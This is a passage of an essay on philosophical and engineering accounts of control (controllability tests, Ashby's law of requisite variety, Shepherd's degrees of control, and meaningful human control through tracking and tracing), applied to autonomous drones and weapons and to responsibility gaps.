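With n state variables, the test uses the columns B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. Their *rank* is the largest number of them that can be chosen so that none can be made by scaling and adding the others. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is n. The trolley's two columns, (0, 1) and (1, 1), aren't multiples of each other, so the rank is 2 and the trolley is controllable.

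The test fails if the state variables also include the air temperature, which we assume stays the same whatever the trolley does, even though the operator has as much power over the trolley as before. With three variables, the test needs three columns, (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and a rank of 3. The last entry in each column is 0, so no combination of pushes can change the temperature. The third column is twice the second minus the first, so the rank is still 2.

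The operator can't control the temperature because the input doesn't affect it, even indirectly. Suppose the third variable were instead a counter that adds the trolley's current position to its total at each step. The lever isn't directly connected to the counter, but it changes the velocity, which changes the position, which changes the count. The third column becomes (2, 1, 1) and the rank is 3, so the lever alone can bring all three variables to any values the operator chooses.

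The rank test applies only to linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles its effect. A car is not linear, and a linear approximation of a parked car fails the test even though the driver can get into the next space by moving back and forth.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the operator can hold the system in a chosen state. She can get the trolley to position 3 with velocity 1, but she can't keep it there, because at the next step it will be at position 4. The test also allows pushes of any strength. If she could change the velocity by at most 1 per step, she would need at least three steps to reach that state, with inputs of 1, 1 and −1.

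More importantly for Rescher's account, the test assumes that nothing else pushes the trolley. If a gust adds 1 to the velocity during the first step, the trolley will be at position 4 after the second step, whatever the operator does during that step. She can correct the error later, but the two inputs that worked in still air no longer guarantee the result.

### How many responses a guarantee needs

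The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), worked out a limit on how well anything can cope with such disturbances. He called it the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). At the start of the chapter on the law, reproduced in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 11* (2019), he sets out to measure how much regulation a thing achieves and to show that this amount has an upper limit.

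Ashby treats regulation as a game. A disturbance moves first, a regulator detects it and responds, and the two moves together determine the outcome. The standard assumption is that if the regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ.

Suppose that six possible gusts push the drone 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 degrees to the right of its course, and that the autopilot has only two corrections, 2 or 5 degrees to the left. If it uses the smaller correction for the three weakest gusts, the drone ends up 1 degree to the left of its course, exactly on course, or 1 degree to the right. If it uses the larger correction for the other three, it gets the same three results.

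No other rule for choosing between two corrections could leave fewer than three outcomes. Any rule has to use one of the two corrections for at least three of the six gusts, and by the standard assumption those gusts lead to different headings. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. The autopilot would need six corrections to hold a single heading against all six gusts.

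Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety that remains in what the regulator is trying to keep steady, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering removes. Measured in bits, variety is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Six gusts have a variety of about 2.58 bits and two corrections have 1 bit, which leaves a minimum of about 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. If a heavier airframe reduced the six gusts to three distinguishable pushes, K would be 1 bit and the minimum would fall to two outcomes.

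In Rescher's terms, an autopilot with two corrections can't assure the fine state "exactly on course", but it can assure the coarse state "within 1 degree of course" and prevent an error of 2 degrees. Ashby also connects regulation with control. If an autopilot could cancel every gust at any heading, the pilot could hold whichever heading she wanted, so her control depends partly on how many corrections the autopilot can make.

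A regulator with enough responses also needs to know which one to use. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* describes the simplest form of this knowledge as a mapping from each disturbance the regulator perceives to the action that suppresses it, as when a thermostat responds to a low temperature by heating. Rescher gives the example of a navigator without such knowledge, the only survivor aboard a wartime aircraft, who frantically tries the controls to find out what they do. Rescher says that he is "in control of" the aircraft, since it responds to everything he does, but doesn't "have control over" it until he can make it serve his purposes. The pilot with the veto would be in a similar position if she couldn't tell a radar from a hospital generator in ten seconds, because she could stop any attack but wouldn't know which ones to stop.

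People disagree about how much Ashby's law tells us. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss useful options. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook about him, describes the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. These views are compatible, because a theorem can be important and still apply only where its assumptions hold.

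Ashby's standard assumption fails for a veto. Refusing an attack has the same outcome whichever radar the drone has proposed, so the pilot needs only one key to prevent an attack on any of them. To be able to send the drone against any one of six radars, she would need six commands. An operator therefore needs fewer commands for negative control than for positive control.

### Selection without desires

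Rescher's definitions mention desired and undesired results, which suggests that only something with desires can control anything. Winning keeps Rescher's contrast between control and influence but does not require the controller to have desires. For Winning, a controller selects among alternatives. When the house picks the number on the rigged wheel, it rules out the other 36, but if it only changes the odds, all 37 numbers remain possible.

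Winning argues that selection needs a basis. A tossed coin doesn't select heads or tails, because nothing about its circumstances determines which result is called for. A controller therefore has to sort its circumstances into kinds and have a response for each kind. An electronic thermostat might sort temperatures into "too cold" and "warm enough", ignoring small differences within each group, and turn the heating on for the first and off for the second. He calls anything that sorts and responds like this an *observer-worker system*. Such a system is also a controller if its responses are all settings of the same control parameter, such as the output of a heater.

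This sorting scheme fixes which response goes with which condition. It gives the controller what Winning calls a perspective, though he doesn't mean that the controller has a mind. He defines control as influence of the right kind and amount on the right aspect of a thing at the right time. What is "right" can depend on either an outside observer's standard or the system's own scheme. Even a light switch has a minimal standard of this sort, since its "on" position goes with the light being on.

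Winning leaves out desires mainly because control occurs in places where nobody seems to have them. Parts of the human nervous system exercise control well below the level of conscious goals. Biologists also explain what happens inside cells, and even the behaviour of single molecules, in terms of control. Winning thinks it makes no sense to attribute desires to things that small, except perhaps as a metaphor. He suspects that we connect control with desire because we mostly notice control where it could serve somebody's purposes.

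A defender of Dennett can answer that his definition never required full desires. In a passage that Winning quotes, Dennett says that a controller's states must include desires "or something 'like' desires" about the states of something else. A cell that detects a shortage of some substance and makes more of it has something like a desire in the same sense as the thermostat, because we can say what would count as success. On this reading, control inside cells is not a counterexample. But "something like desires" then becomes a very weak requirement, and the two sides may differ about cells only in how they describe the same facts.

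They do disagree about some machines. Winning denies that the Watt governor is a controller in its own right. As the engine speeds up, the governor's arms rise and gradually reduce the steam, but the device never sorts speeds into "too fast" and "slow enough". He calls it a mere regulator and says that the people who use it do the controlling. He treats some thermostats the same way. Yet he counts a light switch as a controller because it has two distinct positions, and a bicycle's gear shifter if it clicks from one gear to the next.

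Winning admits that this departs from ordinary usage, but he thinks that without a limit of this kind almost anything would count as a controller. The sun would control the planets, for example, because it keeps them in their orbits. Dennett's definition already excludes the sun, since nothing about the sun represents an orbit that the planets ought to follow. It doesn't have to exclude the governor, which an engineer can set to hold one speed or another. Replacing a smooth thermostat with one that rounds to the nearest degree makes little difference to how well it heats a room, so it would be odd if only the second could control the temperature.

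Winning's bare standard is also poor at identifying mistakes. Suppose someone wires a drone's autopilot backwards, so that it steers left whenever it should steer right. The autopilot still sorts its inputs and selects a heading for each, and by its own scheme every wrong turn is the appropriate response. Winning accepts that a minimal controller has no standard of malfunction, and says that one must come from an outside observer or an additional mechanism that monitors the controller. On Dennett's definition, the autopilot fails because it can't bring the drone to the heading it is supposed to hold.

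## Control as dependable success and foresight

By Rescher's standard, a basketball player who sinks nine free throws in ten only influences whether the next one goes in, because she can't guarantee it. Most people would say she controls the ball very well. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd (2013) agrees with them in *The contours of control*. He thinks control comes in degrees, and that people have more of it the more often their behaviour would match their intentions across a well-chosen set of circumstances.

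### What a lucky shot lacks

Shepherd separates having control from exercising it on a particular occasion. Suppose Becky, a basketball player, wants to sink a shot without the ball touching the rim or the backboard. Shepherd holds that an intention contains a plan, and hers might be to face the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through and score. To exercise control, what she does must at least roughly match the plan, and a closer match generally means more control. A clean shot matches it perfectly. If the ball hits the rim and drops in, she has still exercised a good deal of control. She has exercised slightly less if it falls an inch shorter and bounces out, and very little if it misses everything.

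But a result can also match a plan by luck. Shepherd describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can and hits a home run. Shepherd therefore adds that the result must be within the range of what the person would usually achieve in similar circumstances. To check this for Becky, we imagine her taking the same shot many times with small changes, such as a slightly heavier ball or more tired legs. If she would usually come about as close to her plan, her clean shot meets this condition. Frankie's home run doesn't, because he would have missed a ball that arrived an inch higher.

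Shepherd's remaining condition is that the behaviour must come about by one of the causal routes normally responsible for the person's successes. Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, explains this with a windblown shot. Suppose someone knocks Becky's elbow, the ball heads wide, and a gust of wind blows it into the basket. She often scores from there, so the result is well within her usual range, but it didn't come about by her normal route, which runs from her eyes and her plan through her arm to the ball, without help from the wind.

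Philosophers speak of *deviant causation* when an intention leads to the intended result by the wrong route. In a case that Shepherd takes from Donald Davidson, a man tries to shoot someone and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the victim. In another, from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over by accident. Many theories require an intention to cause an action "in the right way", which is difficult to define. "In a controlled way" may be correct, but using it to define control would be circular. Shepherd avoids this circularity by asking how often a route works, and trying to kill people by frightening pigs would hardly ever work.

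*The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021) rewords this condition so that it requires a route to lead to success often enough when the person takes it, rather than to account for most of the person's successes. Under the new wording, left-handed shots can meet the condition for a right-handed player who seldom takes them but usually scores when she does. These shots account for few of her successes, but nobody would call them flukes.

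Because Shepherd's account relies on frequency, it has an odd consequence. If the nervous philosopher's hand shook in just the right way whenever he wanted to knock over a glass, the shaking would be a dependable route, and Shepherd would apparently have to say that he controlled the glass. Shepherd accepts something close to this. He imagines a player whose shots keep taking strange bounces on the rim and going in, and says that if the strange route is dependable in those circumstances, it isn't deviant. *From causation to conscious control* (2023) argues that his account fails to distinguish control from mere causation, and so leaves the problem of deviant routes unsolved. The shaking hand suggests why someone might think so, since the philosopher doesn't seem to be the one moving it. The objection has less force for machines, because an engineer would be happy with any route that worked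 every time.

Gentry argues that machines can meet Shepherd's conditions if we replace intentions with goals, including goals their designers have given them. His example is a camera's autofocus. A sensor compares two images of the same subject, calculates how far apart they are and sends a correction to the lens, repeating this until the images coincide. The autofocus does this dependably even when the subject is moving, so Gentry says it controls the lens, while the photographer controls the autofocus by switching it on and pointing the camera. The pilot and the drone's autopilot share control in much the same way.

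### Measuring control

Having control, for Shepherd, is a matter of how often one would succeed. In the notation used for Rescher, let a be what A does when A intends B to be in state s, and let C be the chosen set of circumstances. As before, a can be a rule that responds to what A sees. A's degree of control over s is then

(number of c in C for which r(a, c) = s) ÷ (number of c in C)

Rescher requires this fraction to be 1. Shepherd lets it take any value from 0 to 1.

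The degree of control depends on what counts as success. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, 0.46 for getting within an inch and 0.82 for getting within five.

Control also depends on the circumstances. An amateur may throw well in his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else. Shepherd also describes Nic, who makes 91% of his free throws but last week missed two that would have won the game. Most of that 91% presumably comes from calmer moments, so it is weak evidence of how well Nic controls the ball when he is frightened. In his later book, Shepherd chooses not to combine such figures. Someone might score 0.8 in one set of circumstances, 0.7 in another and 0.26 in a third, and averaging these scores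 would hide why they differ. He compares a person's control to a histogram with many dimensions.

Suppose there are three radars in the area, and the hunting drone attacks a radar in 95 of every 100 searches and is equally likely to find any of them first. The pilot's degree of control is 0.95 if she wants it to attack any of the three, but only about 0.32 if she wants it to attack radar 2.

Suppose the pilot wants radar 2 and the drone happens to find it first. Shepherd discusses Dwight, a basketball player who makes half his free throws. If nothing relevant differs between the causes of his hits and those of his misses, the difference in outcome is noise, and Dwight exercises no more control when he scores than when he misses. By the same reasoning, the pilot exercises no more control over which radar the drone attacks when it finds radar 2 first than when it finds radar 1 first.

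Since the fraction covers one intention at a time, it can be high for someone who has only one option. Shepherd imagines an angel that moves at random and is balanced so precariously on the head of a pin that any movement will make it fall. It falls whenever it intends to, and Shepherd accepts that it succeeds without deviance. The person with the jammer, who could only send the drone home, would also get a perfect score. By Dennett's definition, neither is in control. An assessment of a weapon that uses Shepherd's fraction should therefore cover several intentions, including the intention that the weapon attack nothing.

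Winning would say that the fraction doesn't measure the degree of control. He imagines someone who drives to a pub, has several drinks and drives home. The steering still works and nobody else is fighting for the wheel, so in his view the driver has as much control as before but controls the car less effectively. Shepherd's account implies that the driver has less control, as most people would say. But Winning's distinction is useful when something goes wrong, because it separates a fault in the driver from a fault in the car.

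### A controller on its first day

Winning also objects to Shepherd's appeal to what is statistically normal. A newly built controller has no past successes, so no causal route is yet "normally responsible" for them. Shepherd's account would then imply that a new thermostat doesn't control the heating when someone first switches it on.

Shepherd had answered a similar worry in a footnote about people who do something for the first time. His set of circumstances is counterfactual, meaning that it consists of situations the agent could be in, whether or not it ever has been. A vase can be fragile even if nobody has ever dropped it. Similarly, a new thermostat controls the heating if it would turn the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. Winning's objection would work against an account based on past records, but Shepherd's account isn't based on them.

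A new drone may have a degree of control of 0.99 or 0.6, and nobody knows which until somebody tests it. Winning would rather identify a controller's causal routes by how it works now, much as biologists trace the path of matter or energy through a system. This is enough for a thermostat, because its wiring diagram shows most of what it would do, but it may not be enough for software that learned to recognise radars from examples. Engineers might follow every step from the sensor to the rudder and still have to test the drone to find out how often it would mistake a hospital generator for a radar.

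Another reason Winning distrusts counterfactual measures is what he calls a *generality problem*. He gives the example of someone who looks out of the window on a foggy night and believes that a friend is walking past under a street light. This is a reliable way to form beliefs if we describe it as seeing in a well-lit place, but not if we describe it as seeing in fog. People who want a particular answer can pick the description that supports it, and a weapon's maker could do the same by counting only clear days in open country.

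Shepherd's later book partly deals with this. To judge a particular action, he says, we have to consider everything relevant about the actual circumstances. If a man is both anxious and well rested, we can't consider only his anxiety or only his rest. If the pilot is about to send her drone into a foggy valley with a hospital in it, she needs the figure for foggy valleys with hospitals. This rules out the maker's trick, but there may be no tests of that combination.

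### Whether 95 in 100 is enough

Suppose that in 100 test searches the drone attacks a radar 95 times and something else five times. Rescher would say that a pilot who launches it and can't intervene afterwards has only influence over whether it attacks a radar. He would say the same if it erred once in a thousand searches, as long as she could do nothing to rule out the error. Shepherd would say that she has a lot of control with the first drone and more with the second, which errs less often.

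Shepherd's account sets no threshold for how much control is enough, and it probably shouldn't, since that depends on what is at stake. A 95% success rate would be exceptional for a basketball player's free throws but unacceptable for a lift's brakes. The threshold also depends on how many times one intends to perform the action. If each search independently has a 5% chance of error, the chance of 20 searches without any error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A commander who orders 20 searches should expect about one error, even though each search will probably go well.

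It matters a great deal whether anyone can tell in advance when the errors will occur. The test records might show this:

| Weather | Searches | Attacks on a radar | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Heavy rain | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 95 | 5 |

The pilot can now avoid the errors by keeping the drone on the ground when it rains. In these tests her degree of control was 1 in dry weather and 0.5 in heavy rain. Even Rescher could grant that she has control in dry weather, if the drone really never errs then. If the five errors had occurred at random, she could not have avoided them this way. An operator who knows only that a weapon errs in 5% of cases is therefore much worse off than one who knows which cases they are.

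However, the drone may sometimes err in dry weather even though it succeeded in all 90 dry searches. If, on average, it erred in one of every 50 dry searches, it would have about a 16% chance of completing 90 without an error.

The success rate also doesn't show what happens in the five failures out of 100. A drone that hits empty ground all five times has the same rate as one that hits five ambulances. Scoring misses by distance, as with Bill's darts, could make the measure worse, because hitting an ambulance parked beside the radar would count as a very near miss. It would be better to define the intention as destroying the radar and hitting nothing else.

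### Knowing how, and knowing what will follow

Someone who can dependably bring about a result usually knows how to do it. The British defence card *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, which splits Dennett's definition into an intention and an ability, also requires this knowledge. It credits the point to *Should we ban killer robots* (2022) by the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker.

The card's first example is a device with an unlabeled on/off switch. A user who doesn't know about the switch isn't in control of the device, although another user who does know could be. This example may well be Baker's, since it comes directly after the reference to him. The card cites no source for its other examples, which include an unmarked dial and a police dog, and they seem to be its own.

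The user who doesn't know about the switch is in much the same position as the burglar in front of the safe. On Shepherd's account, this kind of ignorance shows up as a low success rate, so knowledge might not be a separate condition for control, but just what usually explains success. Either way, a label that tells people about the switch can give them control over the machine without changing anything the machine does. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centred theories of control*, examine the idea that control requires knowledge, and distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A soldier who has turned the device off in the dark for years may be unable to say where the switch is, though her hand always finds it. A recruit who has read the manual can say where it is but may still fumble for it under fire. The soldier seems to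 have more control, which suggests that knowing how matters more here.

The unmarked dial lets a user choose left or right but not how far. According to the card, this might be "bare control" but is unlikely to count as meaningful control. Suppose the dial steers the drone, and the pilot wants to turn 30 degrees to the left. She knows which way to turn the dial, so she can assure the coarse state "heading further left", but without markings she doesn't know how far to turn it. Markings would solve the problem, and so would live video, since she could turn the dial slowly and stop when the drone was pointing the right way. Feedback can therefore make up for some lack of foresight, at least when the controller has time to use it.

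Foresight can also make up for a lack of feedback. Someone who throws a stone at a window and runs away before it lands doesn't need to watch to know what will happen. Likewise, a person who launches a weapon that nobody can recall has to know everything that matters before launch.

Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes how an attack can go badly wrong even when people choose the target. During NATO's campaign in Yugoslavia in May 1999, a US aircraft accidentally hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. The Central Intelligence Agency, relying partly on faulty maps, had supplied coordinates about 500 yards from the intended target, a supply warehouse, and the review process failed to catch the mistake. Such a bomb can have an excellent record of hitting its coordinates even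 when, as here, the planners don't know what is there.

The police dog is a harder case, because a dog selects some of its own states. The card describes a well-trained, well-treated dog that acts out of character because of an unexpected change in its surroundings, and says that this doesn't mean the handler did anything wrong. If the change was predictable, or the training poor, the handler might be entirely responsible. The example also shows how someone can control an animal that chooses its own actions, which is a separate question from blame for unforeseen harm. The handler can't decide when the dog bites, but he can train it, learn what frightens it and leave it at home on the night of a firework display.

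People can know that an outcome is likely without intending it, contrary to the card's claim. A commander who knows that about five attacks in 100 will hit the wrong target foresees those errors without wanting any of them. Foreseeing the errors also doesn't give the commander control over each one. If nobody can tell in advance which attacks will go wrong, the commander can only accept the risk or cancel all 100.

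### Dogs, mercenaries and new machines

Baker (2021) thinks armies have faced this situation before. In *The Robot Dogs of War*, he looks for parallels in military history and current practice rather than science fiction, and finds them in mercenaries and military working dogs. His later book uses the same comparison to discuss trust, reliability, control, accountability, motivation and dignity. He concludes that these issues pose serious challenges, but that even together they don't justify a ban on autonomous weapons. According to UNSW's *Should we ban killer robots* (2022), the book draws on his time on an international panel of researchers that advised national delegations to the UN debate about such weapons.

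Armies use mercenaries and dogs, and both make some choices for themselves. A mercenary decides when to shoot and sometimes whether to turn up. A dog decides which scent to follow and, once its handler lets go of the leash, how to bring somebody down. Few people think that a dog is out of control merely because it makes these choices. If that is right, then a weapon isn't out of control merely because it selects its own targets.

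I think the argument succeeds against anyone who holds that control and self-selection are incompatible.

Armies' long use of mercenaries shows that commanders were willing to accept a certain level of control, but it shows less about how much control is enough. Some mercenaries changed sides for better pay, which suggests that the level commanders accepted was sometimes low.

The comparison is also weaker for a new machine than for a familiar animal. People have worked with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what makes them bolt, bite or freeze. A handler who has spent months with one dog also knows its temperament. Even a young dog on its first deployment belongs to a familiar kind, and so does a mercenary who is new to the unit, because his employer knows a good deal about people in general. A new type of drone may have no record of its own, and there may be no similar machines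 whose records are a useful guide. In Shepherd's terms, the drone may have a success rate as high as the dog's, but its operator has much less reason to believe that it does.

A handler also usually works close to the dog, can see what it is doing and may be able to call it back. Much of the handler's control comes from this rather than from the dog's good character. A drone searching a distant valley without a radio link is like a dog whose handler has released it in a strange town and driven away. The comparison with a handler's dog is fairer if the drone has a good link and a working abort key.

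Machines are easier to learn about than dogs in one respect, because they can be copied. If a manufacturer puts the same software and sensors into 100 drones, we can learn something about all of them by testing a few. But the drones also share their faults. A decoy that fools one dog in 20 will probably fool about five dogs in 100, while a decoy that fools one drone may fool all 100 at once.

Testing could therefore supply some of the record that a new machine lacks. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar proposal, calling for "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons in place of meaningful human control. A drone that errs once in 100 searches has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 searches without an error, so 300 error-free searches would be fairly good evidence that a drone errs less often than that. But this evidence would apply only to conditions like those in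 the tests, and an enemy would have good reason to create different ones.

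## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Even a drone that errs once in a thousand searches will eventually attack something it shouldn't, such as a hospital generator. People will then ask who is to blame. The pilot may have followed her training, the engineers may have tested the software as thoroughly as anyone could expect, and it makes no sense to punish the drone. Philosophers developed the fourth account of control largely to deal with cases like this.

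### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 in a paper about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. When a machine changes its own rules by learning, neither its makers nor its users have enough control over what it does.
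3. We can't blame the machine, because it isn't a moral agent.
4. So when such a machine does something terrible, we can't fairly blame anyone, even though someone ought to answer for it.

Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that self-driving cars raise the same problem when they make errors their developers couldn't reasonably have predicted. Da Silva describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us assign and how much we strongly feel someone should bear. Victims may then struggle to get compensation, or even an apology or an explanation.

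According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, Sparrow took the gap as a reason not to deploy such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thought we couldn't do without learning machines, because some of the tasks we need them for are too complicated for a fixed program.

Premise 2 is the most doubtful, and whether it is true depends on what control requires. If blame required Rescher's power to guarantee a result, an archer who shot a bystander on a windy day could say that he never had that power. If blame required the power to steer at the moment of harm, a rifleman could make the same excuse, because he can't redirect a bullet in flight. Neither excuse is convincing, so the control that blame requires must be weaker than a guarantee, and having had it earlier must be enough.

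### From a slogan to a list of requirements

The phrase *meaningful human control* entered the debate in 2013. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) credits it to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who was urging the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes wanted the rules to centre on such control over individual attacks, but his group said little at first about what that would involve.

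Three years later, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote a briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, doesn't have control in any sense that matters. The word "meaningful" refers to whatever more is needed for control to be sufficient. Roff and Moyes say that diplomats still have to work out how much more that is, and that the answer will be partly political.

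They list four things that increase human control over a technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the result they want, how the technology works and where they are using it.
- A person acts while that information is still up to date, and something or someone can intervene in time.
- People know that they will have to answer for what they do or fail to do.

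Most of this list is familiar from the earlier accounts. Shepherd and Baker would also ask for predictable technology and accurate information, and timely intervention resembles Dennett's power to steer, except that Roff and Moyes allow another machine to intervene. None of the earlier definitions mentions accountability.

Roff and Moyes also think that control has to begin before the fighting. Designers and trainers shape it in advance, commanders exercise it during an attack, and courts and inquiries enforce it afterwards. If a weapon's designers gave a commander no way to find out what it will do, she can't make up for that.

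Diplomats have since moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", though Wood thinks the ideas behind it are much the same. An engineer can't work out what to build from either phrase, and a list of things that increase control doesn't define control.

### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the debate about free will to try to supply the missing theory. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have *guidance control* over it. Guidance control places two requirements on the process in the person that leads to the action.

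The process has to be *moderately reasons-responsive*, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees someone in the street who needs help. He knows that he ought to go out and could do so without serious risk, but his phobia keeps him indoors. He recognises the reason but can't act on it. Someone on a powerful drug might not even recognise it.

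The process also has to be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has adopted a random process and is still responsible for the result. By contrast, a brainwashed person's behaviour may respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

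Guidance control differs from the power to steer. Suppose the pilot flies her drone north because the search is most urgent there. Her supervisor has a second joystick and would override her if she tried to turn, but she never tries and he never touches it. By Dennett's definition she doesn't control the heading, because she couldn't make the drone fly east. She can still have guidance control over flying it north, since her own decision led to it and that decision responded to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza judge guidance control by the process that actually operated, and they don't require that the person could have brought about anything else.

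Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. On this view, the hunting drone and the people who design, launch and supervise it make up one decision-making process. We can then ask whether the whole process responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anyone, as Fischer and Ravizza do for a mind.

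### Tracking

The first condition, *tracking*, is that the process has to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal on television, and you leave the room when Federer is about to win. When you come back, you see him win match point and switch off the television. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play then resumes and Federer wins. Your belief that he is champion is true, and you had good grounds for it. On Nozick's view you still didn't know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost, so your belief wasn't tracking the result.

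A weapon's sensors track whether there are children at the target if they would report children when some were there and would report none when there were none. A good record isn't enough to show that the sensors do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

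The condition requires the weapon to track the facts and also to change its behaviour when people's reasons change. Suppose the commander learns that the enemy has abandoned a radar, so there is no longer any point in destroying it. If the drone would still attack it, the drone isn't tracking her reasons at that moment, however well it detects radars.

We can put this in the earlier notation. Let h stand for the relevant human reasons and c for the circumstances. Let q(h, c) be the state that those reasons favour in those circumstances, and let r(h, c) be the state that the people and the machine together bring about. Tracking requires that

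r(h, c) = q(h, c)

across a wide enough range of reasons and circumstances. Shepherd's fraction asks how often the system ends up in one intended state s. Here the right state can change from case to case, so a weapon that hits a radar every time may do badly, because in some of those cases the reasons favoured hitting nothing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the match to be imperfect. They say that we may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, and that a hospital robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a shop robot. Tracking is therefore a matter of degree, like Shepherd's control, and it raises the same difficulty of choosing which circumstances to count.

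### Tracing

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold that person responsible for those effects. A commander who could have learned these things from the manual but ignored it can still be held responsible.

Philosophers usually explain tracing with a drunk driver. At the moment of the crash he may be too drunk to control anything, but we trace his responsibility back to when he chose to drink, knowing he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, we would hold that person responsible instead.

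With complex machines, responsibility often traces back through several people. An airliner's collision avoidance system can steer it away from another aircraft, and pilots normally defer to the system in an emergency. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check beforehand whether such a system will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check for him. If he does neither and is then locked into a manoeuvre that causes a crash, his responsibility traces back to that omission. But he must rely on engineers and inspectors for much of what he knows, and if they failed him, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers therefore have a duty not to make such checks impossible or needlessly hard.

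### One attack, step by step

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar beside a village school, but only if no children are nearby. Her drone has no radio link after launch, and its sensors detect radar signals but not people. She launches it on a school day. By chance the children are away on a trip, and the drone destroys the radar without hurting anyone.

The attack did what she wanted, but in the same way that the program got the wolves right. It fails the tracking condition because the drone would still have dived if the children had been at school.

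She could ask the engineers for a sensor that detects people, or she could meet the condition by limiting the circumstances the drone will face. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had a lane to itself, because it would never meet any. Similarly, the commander could launch the drone at night, after surveillance had shown that the school was empty, and set it to shut down after an hour. The drone's abilities would be the same, but in the circumstances likely to arise during that hour, its behavior would match what she has reason to want. A caretaker might still come back for his keys. Whether that possibility counts depends on how likely it is and on how wide a range of circumstances we require the match to hold across.

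To meet the tracing condition, somebody has to know both that the drone can't detect people and that they will have to answer for the attack. The commander may well meet it if her training was good. But Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists many things a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether her staff could deactivate it, and how well they have trained. An official procedure can require her to assess all this even if she isn't able to.

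Responsibility can also fall between two people:

| Person | Understands the drone's limits | Accepts that they must answer for its attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Yes | No, because he thinks that is the commander's job |
| Commander | No, because she overestimates the drone | Yes |

Each part of the condition is met somewhere in this chain, but no one person meets both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intended to misuse it, and that there is a responsibility gap.

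### A weapon that nobody can steer

In the night attack, both conditions can hold even though nobody can stop or redirect the drone after launch. Wood gives a more realistic example, an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets with radar, microphones and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. The soldiers who use it know this, so they send it where there are no building sites, or at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out. They also limit the area it searches and how long it stays active.

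If the soldiers have chosen the time and place well, the weapon will attack tanks and spare farmers, as the soldiers have reason to want. The soldiers also know the weapon's limits and their own responsibility. The weapon therefore meets the tracking and tracing conditions about as well as a weapon can. By Dennett's definition, however, the soldiers' control over it ended at launch.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone to be close to the weapon at the time. They thought the weapons of 2018 were too inflexible to start attacks unsupervised in a place as disorderly as a battlefield, but left open the possibility that later ones would be flexible enough.

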